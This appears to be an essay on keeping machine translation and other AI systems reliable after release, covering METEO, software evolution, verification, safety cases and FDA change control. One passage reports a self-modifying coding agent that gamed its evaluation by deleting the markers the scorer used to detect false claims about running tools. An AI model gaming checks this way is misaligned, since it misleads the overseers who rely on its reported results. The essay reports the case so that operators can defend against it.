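A vendor can also retire a model while a customer's contract is still running. In July 2023 OpenAI announced that it would shut down a group of older models, including text-davinci-003, on January 4, 2024. Customers who had fine-tuned one of these models had to fine-tune a replacement to keep a specialised version. Anthropic also gave about six months' notice when it told developers on June 30, 2025 that it would retire Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026.

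Updating a model is optional until the provider retires the old one. The operator then has to switch by a deadline, even if the old model still translates the operator's texts perfectly well. Someone has to choose a successor, adjust the instructions, check that the new model follows the glossary, and look for regressions.

The sample sizes worked out earlier give a rough idea of how long the reviewing alone takes. Detecting a rise in the error rate from 5% to 6.8% takes about 5,400 sentences, half from each model. Assuming a reviewer needs one minute per sentence, that is 90 hours for each language, or 630 hours for seven. Fewer sentences are usually enough if both models translate the same ones, which is another reason to store the old model's output.

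An operator can avoid the forced retirement of a model by running it on its own computers, as Ford did with its translation software, partly for security. Nobody outside the organization can then withdraw or alter the model, but the operator must maintain the servers and update the software itself. The model still grows more outdated until someone replaces it.

### Who looks after smaller languages?

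Suppliers have a reason to maintain translators for Spanish or German, because many customers pay for them. In 2012, Ford's team could not buy a translator for Thai or Romanian, although millions of people speak each language. By 2015, Ford and Systran had built both because Ford, a large customer, needed them. A smaller company would probably have gone without.

Models that cover a hundred languages have made this first step much easier, but people still have to notice the mistakes. At the Weather Service, bilingual staff and Lilt's linguists review translations and correct the model. Training a model for a new language takes about three months, and the corrections continue after that. The agency covers five languages, including Samoan, for which it can draw on far fewer forecasters than for Spanish. King County has to provide alerts in at least two dozen languages.

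Much of the work on small languages happens outside companies. Volunteers and university researchers write dictionaries and grammar rules for Apertium, a free translation system, including some for Northern Sámi. Anyone can correct an entry without asking a supplier, but the quality depends on whether somebody has time to do the work.

Sometimes the maintainers also have to settle the terminology. Plesco and Rychtyckyj found that some countries where Ford had recently started operating had no established words for manufacturing processes, because the industry was new there. Local employees had to agree on the words before anyone could add them to a glossary.

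## Do any AI problems stay solved?

Some AI problems need no upkeep once they are solved. In *Checkers Is Solved* (2007), Schaeffer and colleagues proved by computer that a game of checkers ends in a draw if neither player makes a mistake. Their program can't lose unless the rules change. A translation system has to handle whatever people write next year, and nobody can prove in advance that it will.

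### Lehman's three classes of program

The computer scientist Meir Lehman drew a similar distinction for software in general. Lehman (1980), in *Programs, Life Cycles, and Laws of Software Evolution*, pointed out that maintenance took about 70% of US spending on programs in 1977, and development only 30%. He divided programs into three classes, which Expressions of Change's *Lehman's SPE-classfication* (2017) summarises:

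- An *S-type* program does something that a specification defines completely. Software that turns "4.30 PM" into "16:30" is correct if it follows the conversion rule, and it stays correct.
- A *P-type* program works on a problem that people can state precisely, but its solution has to approximate the real world. The equations for moving air are well known, for example, but a weather forecasting program has to simplify the atmosphere to finish in time.
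- An *E-type* program mechanises a human or social activity and becomes part of it. Once air-traffic controllers rely on a program, airports can schedule more flights, and the controllers then need the program to handle the extra flights.

Translation is an E-type problem because no specification lists the correct translations of every sentence, and because cheap translation changes what people translate. For example, people now translate menus, though hardly anyone would have paid a translator to read one to them.

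Lehman's law of continuing change applies to this class. The notes *Laws of Software Evolution* reproduce the 1996 wording, in which an E-type program that people use "must be continually adapted else it becomes progressively less satisfactory".

"Law" is a strong word for this. Lehman (1980) conceded that no immutable law of nature governs how programs evolve, because people make the changes in response to fault reports and user requests. He and his colleague László Belady had drawn their early conclusions largely from IBM software. Later researchers tested the laws on open-source programs, with mixed results. Godfrey and Tu found in 2000 that the Linux kernel was growing faster and faster, although Lehman's work had led them to expect growth to slow as the program became more complex. A literature review by Herraiz and colleagues (2013) found the law of continuing change had held up better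 than most of the others.

That support is weaker than it sounds, because most of these studies measured changes to the code of long-lived, active projects. They show that successful programs keep changing, but they didn't test whether users would have become dissatisfied if the programmers had stopped. A program that nobody changed but people kept using would be a better test, and the typesetting program TeX comes close. Its author, Donald Knuth, announced in 1990 that he would add no more features and only repair serious bugs, and mathematicians still use it. But TeX could stay the same partly because other programmers have since written extended versions that handle modern fonts and more of the world's scripts.

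### METEO, the weather translator

The best counterexample in translation is METEO, which translated Canadian weather forecasts from English into French for more than twenty years. According to *The METEO System* (Thouin, 1982), a government translator suggested the idea because forecasts were repetitive. Researchers at the University of Montreal built the system, and it went into regular use in May 1977.

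Forecasts use few words and few kinds of sentence. METEO reduced a typical sentence to a weather condition, sometimes followed by an expression of change and a second condition. In *From the Real World to Real Words*, Langlais, Leplus and colleagues (2005) studied over 4 million pairs of sentences from forecasts issued in 2002 and 2003, and counted only about 10,000 different words. In a later sample, 83% of the sentences had already appeared word for word in the earlier forecasts. The share rose to 87% when the researchers treated all days, months and telephone numbers as interchangeable.

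METEO also passed a whole sentence to a human translator if a word was missing from its dictionary or the sentence didn't fit its grammar. A new word therefore took some of a translator's time but did not lead to a wrong forecast. Today's neural translators lack this protection because they always produce some output. METEO's rule could not catch a familiar word with a new meaning, but that is probably rare in weather forecasts.

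People often cite METEO's success rate as 80%. That is the share of sentences it translated without human help, not the share it got right, because translators could not yet reread the sentences it had accepted. It was also 80% of a selection. Thouin's figures are 18,000 words a day for the whole weather translation unit, of which METEO received about 11,000:

11,000 × 80% = 8,800 words, or 49% of the unit's work

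METEO was not designed to translate the other texts, such as ice warnings and general descriptions of the weather. A 1985 evaluation described by Langlais and colleagues is better evidence of quality. It compared METEO's output with the final revised text for 1,257 sentences from a single day and found that only 11% differed, excluding errors caused by typing mistakes in the English.

### What METEO still needed

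METEO's grammar came close to being finished. By 1982 Thouin thought it had "reached some kind of ceiling" and that rarer cases were not worth the effort. Langlais and colleagues believed little had changed since 1985 except the dictionaries and the computers. They may be wrong about the later years, since they assume METEO was still running in 2002, when it had already been replaced.

The work around the grammar continued. For the first three years, translators checked printouts of the output for weaknesses and requested improvements. Joscelyne (1992) reports in *John Chandioux's GramR* that the load had grown from the 7,000 words a day originally specified to about 50,000, partly because each bulletin was valid for a shorter time. By then, people were rereading the output. John Chandioux, whose company ran the system, had also won a new contract in 1991 to update its programming language.

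METEO depended so much on its Canadian texts that its grammar could not simply be reused for American forecasts. In *"Specialized" Machine Translation*, Chandioux and Grimaila (1996) describe a version that their company built for the Atlanta Olympics, where forecasters wrote very differently. The company installed nine versions of the new grammar, starting a few hours before the opening ceremony, and based the changes on the previous days' reports. Within days, the name of one venue went from "Georgia Horse Park" to "Horse Park" to "GHP", and a forecaster had started to write "tommorrow". Chandioux and Grimaila report a success rate of 93.2% without explaining how it was measured. They conclude that a translation system must "grow and evolve" with its users' needs. They had an interest in saying so because they sold such systems, but the changes in the forecasters' wording support their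 conclusion.

METEO's end had little to do with its translations. According to the Canadian International Trade Tribunal (2002), which heard Chandioux's complaint about losing the contract, the company had been the only supplier for about 23 years when the government invited competing bids. Both bidders passed a two-week test. The department that ran the tender argued that translation quality was not at issue and that price had decided the outcome. The tribunal found some scoring errors but let the result stand.

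The request for the new system covered "maintenance and continuous development", so the buyer expected to keep paying even though the problem had been solved. The winner's contract was worth C$437,844 for two years. Options for three more years, at prices rising by 5% a year, would bring the total to about C$1.2 million. These sums include both supplying the system and maintaining it, with no separate figure for maintenance. Bidders also had to state whether they could translate parts of warnings, ice bulletins and weather summaries, which the original METEO did not attempt.

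Those harder texts still need people. Environment Canada's *Request for Information regarding the provision of Artificial Intelligence Models for Translation* (2024) describes alerts that can include free text by a meteorologist. A machine drafted the translation, and human translators on call day and night corrected it. They aimed to finish 90% of the most urgent jobs within two minutes. In the 2022–23 financial year, the department issued about 39,300 alerts and bulletins, containing roughly 2.2 million words to translate. It wanted to automate the work fully and possibly add the Inuit language Inuktitut. It also asked suppliers how they would maintain and retrain their models. Its notice *Demonstration of a Generative AI Translation Tool Specialized in Meteorological Jargon* (2026) suggests that it was still looking for a tool in January 2026.

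METEO is good evidence that translation of a narrow kind of text can stay nearly solved for two decades. Its record gives much less reason to hope that spending on maintenance can end, or that translating only such texts will be enough.

### Making people write for the machine

Weather forecasters already wrote in a narrow style. Other organisations can impose one with a *controlled language*, which limits the words and sentence structures authors may use. Simplified Technical English, which aircraft makers use for maintenance manuals, has a dictionary of about 900 approved words, and companies add their own technical terms. Most approved words have a single meaning. "Follow", for example, means only "come after", so authors have to write "obey the instructions" instead of "follow the instructions". A sentence in an instruction can have at most 20 words. Ford also used a controlled language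 for its assembly instructions.

This keeps the inputs and their correct answers nearly constant, so there is little distribution shift, but the acceptance standard can still change.

Rules for writing source texts limit writers' freedom and require training. The operator also needs authority over the writers, which a company has over its engineers but a free translation website doesn't have over its visitors. Even people who are given rules break them. Many of the sentences METEO rejected came from forecasters who had ignored the existing standards for bulletins. Thouin inferred that stricter rules written for the machine "would have been a mistake", although nobody had tried them.

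The rulebook also needs maintenance. For each new aircraft part, somebody has to approve a name in every language, and the organisation behind Simplified Technical English still publishes new editions of the standard.

A more drastic solution is to write the forecast in each language directly from the data, without translating. *Bilingual Generation of Weather Forecasts in an Operations Environment* (Bourbeau, Carcagno and colleagues, 1990) describes software that did this for marine forecasts in English and French, so there was no source sentence to misread. But Langlais and colleagues found fifteen years later that meteorologists preferred writing their own reports to choosing from templates, and that no such generator seemed to be in daily use on METEO's scale.

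### Can larger models work out what is new?

METEO needed a person to handle every unknown word, but a large language model can often infer the meaning from context. In the Korean experiments from 2026, one example sentence nearly tripled the share of new words that commercial models could define, and a translator usually sees more than one sentence. As models improve, they should need fewer glossary entries.

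The models still failed on more than two thirds of those words, and some changes can't be inferred at all. A model can't tell from an English sentence about Turkey that the United Nations now requires "Türkiye". It has to learn of such official decisions from another source. In November 2025, Environment and Climate Change Canada introduced colour-coded weather alerts (*Government of Canada announces new weather alert system to help protect Canadians*, 2025), so a translator needs the official wording for them in English and French.

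The Canadian government also expects to keep updating its newest translator, GCtranslate, which it began rolling out to the whole civil service in April 2026. The system was trained on the Translation Bureau's large collection of professional translations. According to the Government of Canada's *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages in the federal public service* (2026), translators assess its output, and developers will retrain it periodically to keep its vocabulary current. This plan doesn't show how much quality would fall without retraining. It may be too cautious, but a government that adopts a translator to save work has little reason to plan unnecessary retraining.

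### Does looking things up replace retraining?

If a model can consult a current glossary or document, its training cutoff matters less. There is strong evidence for this when the glossary or document is correct. At WMT in 2026, the best systems used the prescribed terms almost as consistently as human translators. Glossary entries are also easy to correct, unlike a model's parameters.

People then have to maintain the sources, because irrelevant or outdated text can cause errors even in a strong model's output. In 2024, for example, the tool that drafted translations of the weather alerts drew only on earlier bulletins and alerts. If it still does, somebody has to remove every example from before November 2025 or mark it as out of date, because those examples predate the colour codes.

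Sources can also disagree. A ministry's website may use one name for a new law while newspapers use another, and both can be current. Software can find both names, but the customer's acceptance standard determines which one to use.

### Can AI agents do the maintenance?

An *AI agent* is a model that carries out a task in many steps using software tools. It could search the news for new terms, draft glossary entries, test them and install an update. This is probably the best argument that upkeep is becoming a minor problem, because it doesn't require language to stop changing.

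AI models can already do part of the work of training and updating AI systems. Liao and Melero's 2026 translator learned partly from examples that another model had written and software had filtered. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues had a model read a passage, write training notes about it and train on them. The model then answered 47.0% of questions about the passage correctly without seeing it, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But it forgot earlier passages as the updates accumulated. It also relied on people, because the researchers had taught it to write useful notes by testing it on questions whose answers people had supplied.

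The glossary estimate based on Ford's system was 2,100 entries a year at 20 minutes each, or 700 hours. If an agent drafted every entry and a person needed only 2 minutes to approve each one, the work would fall to 70 hours a year.

Removing the person too would save those 70 hours, but the result would then depend on how independent the remaining checks are. Suppose 5% of the drafts, or 105 entries, are wrong. A reviewer who catches 90% of the mistakes lets about 10 through. A second model with the same gaps in its knowledge might catch only 20% and let 84 through. These rates are invented, but a similar problem appeared on the 2026 WMT test, where GPT-5.5 did much better against references it had partly written than with human judges.

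An agent may also change the check instead of fixing the fault. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues let a programming agent repeatedly rewrite its own code, and its success rate on a set of real software problems rose from 20% to 50%. In a separate trial, they asked it to stop claiming to have run tools it had not run. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring software used to detect such claims, although the instructions forbade this. The researchers found out by inspecting the changes. Agents have improved a great deal since, which makes real repairs more likely to succeed but could also make such shortcuts harder to spot.

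An operator can reduce the risk by keeping the test sentences, the scoring software and the power to approve a release out of the agent's reach. People then do much less of the routine work, but they still have to decide which sources to trust and what counts as an error. They also have to check a sample of the output, chosen independently of the agent.

### When good enough counts as finished

A translator doesn't have to be perfect for its users to stop caring about its errors. Let R₀ be its error rate at release, τ the highest error rate that users accept, and *g* the number of percentage points by which the error rate rises each year. If the rise is steady, the system stays acceptable for

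T = (τ − R₀) / g

years. With an invented error rate of 2%, a limit of 5% and a rise of 1 point a year, that gives 3 years. A better model that starts at 1% and gets worse by half a point a year lasts 8 years. If the company would replace it after five years anyway, nobody needs to update it for the sake of quality, and for that company the problem is solved. But if users come to expect an error rate of at most 3%, the 8 years shrink to 4.

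This works best when errors do little harm and users can recognise them. A tourist who wants the gist of a menu could probably use the same frozen model for years. It works badly for storm alerts, because a low average error can include one mistranslated sentence that sends a family to the wrong floor, and an operator who stops checking won't know when *g* has changed.

A task can also end because no new input arrives. Once a historian is satisfied with the translation of a closed archive of letters, the translator doesn't need to keep up with new slang.

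## What does a test or proof made before release establish?

A company that plans to run a machine translation system unchanged for several years relies on an error rate measured before release. Suppose reviewers check 3,000 randomly chosen sentences for serious errors, such as a wrong dosage in a medical leaflet, and find none. The system may still make such errors, but they are probably rare.

A short calculation shows how rare. If a share *p* of all sentences contain a serious error, and errors are independent of each other, the chance of finding none in *n* sentences is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about

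3 / n

Suppose reviewers check a random sample of 3,000 translated sentences and find no serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors were above 0.1%, reviewers would find at least one in more than 95% of such samples. The result therefore supports, with 95% confidence, a true rate below about 0.1%. A service that translates 100,000 sentences a day could still make almost 100 serious errors a day. Supporting a limit of one in a million would take about 3 million sentences with no serious errors.

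The limit also depends on how the company ran the test. If reviewers notice only 80% of serious errors, the limit rises to 0.125%. If the sample came from news articles, the limit doesn't apply to medical leaflets. The reviewers also counted only what the rules at the time defined as a serious error. Testing version after version until one passes weakens the result too. If a developer tests 20 versions on separate samples, and each has a true serious-error rate of 0.1%, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes.

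Requiring zero errors can also be too strict. A translator with a true serious-error rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the limit, would fail this test 26% of the time. The company could instead plan from the start to check about 4,750 sentences and allow one serious error. Passing that test would support the same limit, and the same translator would fail it only about 8% of the time.

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) consider a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver having to intervene. Its failure rate under the same conditions is probably below one per million miles, with about 63% confidence. At 95% confidence, the limit is three failures per million miles. They add that the result might stop holding if human drivers get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them.

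### How much worse can a system get after release?

There is a mathematical limit on how far the error rate can rise. It uses the notation from the beginning, where R₀ is the risk at release, Rₜ the risk at a later time, and ℓ₀ and ℓₜ the losses under the old and new acceptance standards. If the loss always lies between 0 and 1, then

Rₜ ≤ R₀ + d + Eₜ[ ℓₜ − ℓ₀ ]

Here *d* is the *total variation distance* between the release data and today's data. Any group of cases, such as sentences about football, makes up some share of each data set. The distance is the largest difference between those two shares for any possible group. It is 0 if the data sets have the same mix of cases and 1 if they have no cases in common. A case is a sentence together with its correct translations, so *d* also covers concept drift.

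The limit holds because the sentences that the system gets wrong by the old standard form one of these groups, so their share can't rise by more than the largest difference for any group. The last term adds the average increase in the loss from the changed standard.

In the running example, the translator got 5% of sentences wrong at release. Sentences with new terms then rose from 0% to 4% of the total, while the mix of the other sentences stayed the same, so *d* is 4%. The stricter standard for formality added 3 points. The error rate can therefore be at most

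5% + 4% + 3% = 12%

The actual rate was 9.8%. The calculation allows for the worst case, in which the translator gets every sentence with a new term wrong and had got every sentence they replaced right. In fact, it translated half of the new sentences correctly and had made errors in 5% of the old ones. *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020), which credits the part of the limit that concerns data to Ben-David and colleagues (2010), calls it over-pessimistic because a real system's errors don't fall on whichever inputs would make the result worst.

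The limit is almost useless for rare errors. The sample of 3,000 sentences contained no serious errors, which supported a serious error rate below 0.1%. After the same 4% shift in the data, the guaranteed limit rises to 4.1%, about 40 times as high, even if the standard has not changed.

Operators also rarely know *d* in advance, because nobody has written the later texts yet. Even afterwards, *d* is hard to measure. Most sentences occur only once, so two samples from the same week can look almost completely different. In the study of Canadian weather forecasts, which are unusually repetitive, 17% of the sentences in a later sample had not appeared in the earlier forecasts. Comparing the samples sentence by sentence would therefore give a distance of at least 17%, even if forecasters were writing exactly as before. Comparing only the mix of topics avoids this problem, but it can underestimate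 the distance, so the limit is no longer guaranteed.

Researchers have proposed other distances that are easier to estimate. *Empirically Estimable Classification Bounds Based on a New Divergence Measure* (2014) describes one for tasks with two possible answers. But that paper's limit, like the earliest ones covered in *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), also depends on how much the right answers have changed, which can't be determined from the incoming texts alone.

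Using a translation system, or another AI system, can also change the data it later receives. *Empirically Measuring Transfer Distance for System Design and Operation* (2021) gives an example from machine maintenance, where mechanics make repairs based on a model's predictions and those repairs change the model's next data.

Since operators can't predict the distance, some limit it by refusing unfamiliar inputs, as METEO did with sentences that contained unknown words.

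### What a proof covers

*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a program meets a *specification*, a precise statement of what it must do. A test covers the inputs that somebody tried. A proof can cover every input in a defined set, including inputs that nobody has written yet:

for every input *x* in the set *X*, the output f(x) meets the specification *S*

If the proof is correct and the parameters stay the same, this statement will still be true in fifty years. But the assumption that *X* and *S* describe how people use the system can become false.

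Suppose a game studio has a proof that its translator preserves every placeholder in texts of up to 500 words, provided the placeholders are in curly brackets. If the programmers switch to square brackets, the proof is still valid but no longer covers the studio's texts. The specification can also go out of date. If a ministry changes an official name, a translator proven to use the name in the glossary will use the old one until someone updates the glossary.

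A correct translation is hard to specify because it depends on the surrounding text, the purpose and the reader. Correctness is easier to specify for computer code. For translating a program from C to Rust, Dalrymple and colleagues specify that both programs must do the same thing for all permitted inputs and that the new one must have none of the listed security flaws. Even this can be difficult, because the two programs may have very different structures. Software can't compare a sentence about a boy's toy box with its translation in this way, because a sentence has no behavior to test.

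Developers could use an automatic quality metric as the specification and try to prove that every translation scores above 0.8. The proof would establish only the scores, and the metric may not cover this year's new words either. A system optimised for high scores may also learn to get them without translating well. In the post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Nora Ammann defends using proofs for AI safety but does not consider them promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal specification of safety.

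Developers can still prove narrower properties. One is *robustness*, which means that small changes to an input don't change the result. For example, a program might decide whether a message is a complaint. If the message has 20 words and each could be replaced by any of 5 synonyms, there are 6²⁰ versions, or about 3.7 quadrillion, which is too many to test. Verification software instead calculates, layer by layer, a range that contains every number the model could produce for any version. If the decision is the same across the whole final range, it is the same for all versions. In large models, these ranges tend to become too wide to prove anything.

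Robustness means that small changes to the input don't change the output. It is less useful for translation, because a different word often needs a different translation. A translator should be robust to changes that don't affect meaning, such as an extra space, but it can still be wrong. It could translate "Both chargers were iced" as a sentence about frozen chargers, with or without an extra space, when the sentence means that petrol cars were blocking them.

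Developers can often prove things more easily about a small program that checks the translation model's output than about the model itself. Such a program could compare the placeholders in the source and the translation, and send the text to a person if any are missing. Developers can prove, without analysing the model's billions of parameters, that the program never lets through a translation with a missing placeholder. This proof still holds when they update the model, whereas a proof about the old parameters does not apply to the new ones.

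### Should AI systems come with proofs?

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone are not enough for AI systems that could do great harm. They propose *guaranteed safe AI*, which has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

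Dalrymple and colleagues give several reasons why tests are not enough. Testers can miss serious faults. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. Attackers look for the inputs that testers missed. A test result also holds only if later inputs are similar enough to the tested ones, and inputs change over time. Powerful AI will itself create new situations, so they think developers should assume that the inputs will come to differ from those tested.

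They compare this with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The comparison gives more support to proofs about machines that obey known physical laws than to proofs about language, where no similar theory exists.

A proof of this kind is only as reliable as its world model. In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues suppose that the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. A guarantee for *n* steps then holds in the real world with a probability of at least

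(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 0.1% per day (an invented figure), that is 97% after 30 days but only 69% after a year. They suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless someone has verified it again. They also recommend monitoring for signs that the world model is wrong, with a trustworthy backup system ready to take over.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its engineers used formal verification to rule out certain failures of the onboard software. They had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that the computer would keep working if a transistor failed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and perfect software would remove only roughly 20% of the failure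 risk.

Ammann replies that a world model doesn't have to be exact to be useful. It can be cautious, for example by stating that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting its value. If that statement is true, a proof based on it is valid. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Ammann's post doubts that anyone can find cautious models that are both true and informative enough to prove anything important. The commenter also calls monitoring an excellent idea, but says it would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. The second objection is not convincing, because the guarantee depends on assumptions and monitoring can show when they no longer hold.

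Dickson also accuses supporters of promising failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe answers that the specification can include probabilities, so a proof might establish only that the probability of harm is below a stated limit. This is a fair correction, but modelling the world remains just as difficult.

Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote an earlier proposal for provably safe systems with Max Tegmark, replied in the comments on Dickson's post that engineers can design new systems to be verifiable, so they don't have to verify arbitrary ones. Another commenter agreed that this could work for what a program itself does, such as never running two motors in opposite directions at once, but said nobody could specify that the program will never trigger an unknown fault in some server elsewhere on the internet. Similarly, the operator of a translation system can prove that it preserves every number in a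 storm warning, but not that every reader will understand where to take shelter.

Another of Dickson's objections applies to hosted models. Even if a supplier publishes a valid proof, a customer cannot check that the model answering over the internet is the one in the proof. A supplier may serve a different model from the one requested, as Together AI did when it redirected requests for one Mistral model to another. Ammann suggests using cryptography and trusted hardware to tie a proof to a particular system, which would require the supplier's cooperation.

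The two sides agree most about software. Zac Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to develop formally verified software, though he says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proving synthetic DNA safe for humans would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds a programme based on Dalrymple's ideas, has moved in that direction. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that the agency cancelled a competition to fund a team to build specialised AI for this work, because general models were improving faster than Dalrymple had expected. According to Ammann's programme thesis *Safeguarded AI* (2026), ARIA moved £18 million to tools for modelling and proof, and the first applications are in cybersecurity.

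Ammann also writes that as AI takes over more of the search for proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to check carefully. These are also the parts that go out of date. Even if an operator could get a new proof for every version of a translator in minutes, somebody would still have to notice changes such as a ministry's new name.

### Safety cases

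A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use. It can combine tests, proofs and human checks. A simple one for a translator of storm warnings might claim that version 3 is safe for translating the agency's English warnings into Spanish, for these reasons:

- Fewer than 1 in 1,000 sentences contain a serious error. The evidence is the test of 3,000 sentences.
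- The system uses the official Spanish names of all warnings. The evidence is a comparison of the glossary with the agency's current list.
- No number disappears from a warning. The evidence is a proof about the program that checks the output.
- The tested sentences resemble the warnings that forecasters write now. This is an assumption until somebody checks it.

Writing the reasons down separately shows which ones a change affects. After the US National Weather Service renamed its heat warning, for example, someone would have had to recheck the second reason in a safety case like this one, but the proof about numbers would still have held.

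Aircraft makers, railways and nuclear plants keep their safety cases up to date for as long as a system is in use, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). The review, which examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model cannot secretly work against its developers, recommends the same for AI. It also recommends stating the model version, setting and capability level for which a safety case is valid. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) also describes a safety case as an ongoing process, because threats, capabilities and the benefits of a system all change.

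In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Cârlan and colleagues proposed software that helps developers revise a safety case as the system and its surroundings change. They borrowed part of the method from UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving vehicles. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) explains that the standard ties each *safety performance indicator* to a particular claim in the safety case. If the indicator crosses its threshold, the claim no longer holds. Some indicators can show a problem before it causes harm, while others, such as accident rates, record harm that has already happened. For a machine translator, an early indicator could be the share of warnings that contain a term missing from the glossary, and a late one could be the number of serious errors reviewers found last month.

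*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) extends this to updates. Developers would compare each new version with the previous one and provide regression tests, indicators and records of who approved the release. They would also date all evidence and link it to earlier versions, so that others would notice if someone presented a test of version 2 as evidence for version 3.

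A safety case can't protect against a danger that nobody thought to include. If the safety case for the storm translator leaves out readers who speak a regional variety of Spanish, no indicator will detect when those readers misunderstand the warnings.

### When to test again

*Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) proposes that AI companies commit to preparing safety cases at set milestones in development and use. Some existing commitments are less definite. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring", and notes that the policy could give more detail on what would make an update necessary. A company that sets those criteria only after a problem appears may be tempted to decide that no update is needed.

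An operator can avoid this by deciding before release what will trigger *revalidation*. Revalidation means repeating the tests that justified the release, using current data and the current standard. The six months in this table are only an example.

| Trigger | What may no longer hold | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Six months since the last check | The test texts, glossary and standard are current | A random sample of this month's texts |
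| A new model version | Test results and proofs for the old version | Both versions on the same sentences |
| A new use | The tests cover the new texts and users' needs | A sample of the new texts, judged by the new users' standard |
| A drift alarm | Depends on what set it off | A small sample of the affected texts |

Elapsed time has to trigger a new check because some changes, such as new senses of old words, may not set off any alarm. The formula from Dalrymple and colleagues gives a rough way to choose the interval. If the assumptions have a 0.1% chance of failing each day, and the operator wants at least a 95% chance that they still hold, the next check is due after 51 days. The operator can only estimate the daily probability, using how often official terms or users' requirements changed in the past. A storm warning service may well need a shorter interval than a website that translates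 restaurant menus.

A new model version, even one the supplier did not announce, needs the broadest check because the old test results may no longer apply. The proof about the checking program, however, remains valid as long as that program stays the same.

A new use is easy to overlook because the system has not changed. A hospital might start using a general office translator for discharge letters, though the 3,000 tested sentences may include none about medication. The translator's operator may not know that the hospital is doing this. Hospital staff can at least learn from a clear statement of the approved uses that nobody has tested the translator for discharge letters.

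A drift alarm usually justifies only a small check at first, because many changes in the data do no harm. A full check of all 3,000 sentences would take 50 hours per language at one minute each. If the small sample contains a serious error, the operator needs a plan for handling translations during the full check. A company can send its product descriptions to human translators for a week, but a weather service can't wait that long to issue a tornado warning. It needs forecasters on call who can translate the warning.

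## How do regulators treat systems that change after approval?

The operator of an ordinary translation tool can update it at any time, but the maker of a medical device often can't, because a regulator approved one particular version. If the approval covers only that version, the maker has a reason to stop updating the device, which then becomes outdated. If it also covers later versions, the regulator is approving versions that nobody has tested, because they don't exist yet.

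The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised about 1,450 devices with AI by June 2026, the first in 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The agency evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, so a significant change generally needs a new submission.

Makers often avoid the extra work by leaving their systems unchanged. *AEGIS*, a paper on governing medical AI, reports that they generally lock a device's model once they have permission to sell it. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* describes the same practice in Europe and attributes it to the cost of a new assessment.

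### Approving changes in advance

The FDA handles changes to approved devices mainly through the *predetermined change control plan*. The maker describes future changes in this plan when it applies to sell the device, and the agency reviews the two together. Congress wrote this option into law in 2022. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects.

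The version it replaced, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), explains the same three parts in detail. First, the maker should list a limited number of specific, testable changes and state whether software will make each one automatically, how often updates will come, and whether every hospital will get the same update. A *modification protocol* then sets out where the data will come from, how the maker will retrain the model, which tests a new version has to pass, and how users will hear about it. The test data must be separate from the training data and should generally come from different sites. Finally, an *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks.

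Changes suitable for a plan include retraining on new data from the same kind of patients, or accepting images from another model of scanner, but not a new intended use. The maker will probably need a new submission before releasing a version that fails its tests or includes a significant change that isn't in the plan, and will generally need one to change the plan itself. Although the guidance isn't binding, an authorised plan is, and a maker that departs from it can end up with a device that is illegal to sell.

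The agency approves a test for new versions instead of approving each version itself. The maker runs that test before patients depend on a new version. Setting the pass mark in advance helps, because the maker can't lower it after a disappointing result.

Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, has been updated in this way. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease it correctly identifies) and specificity (the share of other patients it correctly rules out). It also had to be *non-inferior* to the previous version in subgroups of patients, meaning it could be worse by no more than a set margin.

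The original targets matter because small losses can add up. Suppose a maker compares each version only with the one before and accepts a loss of up to δ percentage points. After *n* updates, the device may have lost as much as

n × δ

If each update is allowed to score up to 1 point below the previous version, sensitivity could fall from 90% to 85% over five updates that all passed. A fixed minimum prevents this, as long as the test patients still resemble current patients.

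Few AI devices have a predetermined change control plan. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them, or 5.4%, had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The researchers suspect a missed opportunity but don't know what holds makers back. I would not read the figure as the share of makers who care about their devices ageing, since a company can also update a device through an ordinary submission. The figure also doesn't show how many of the 43 plans have led to an update.

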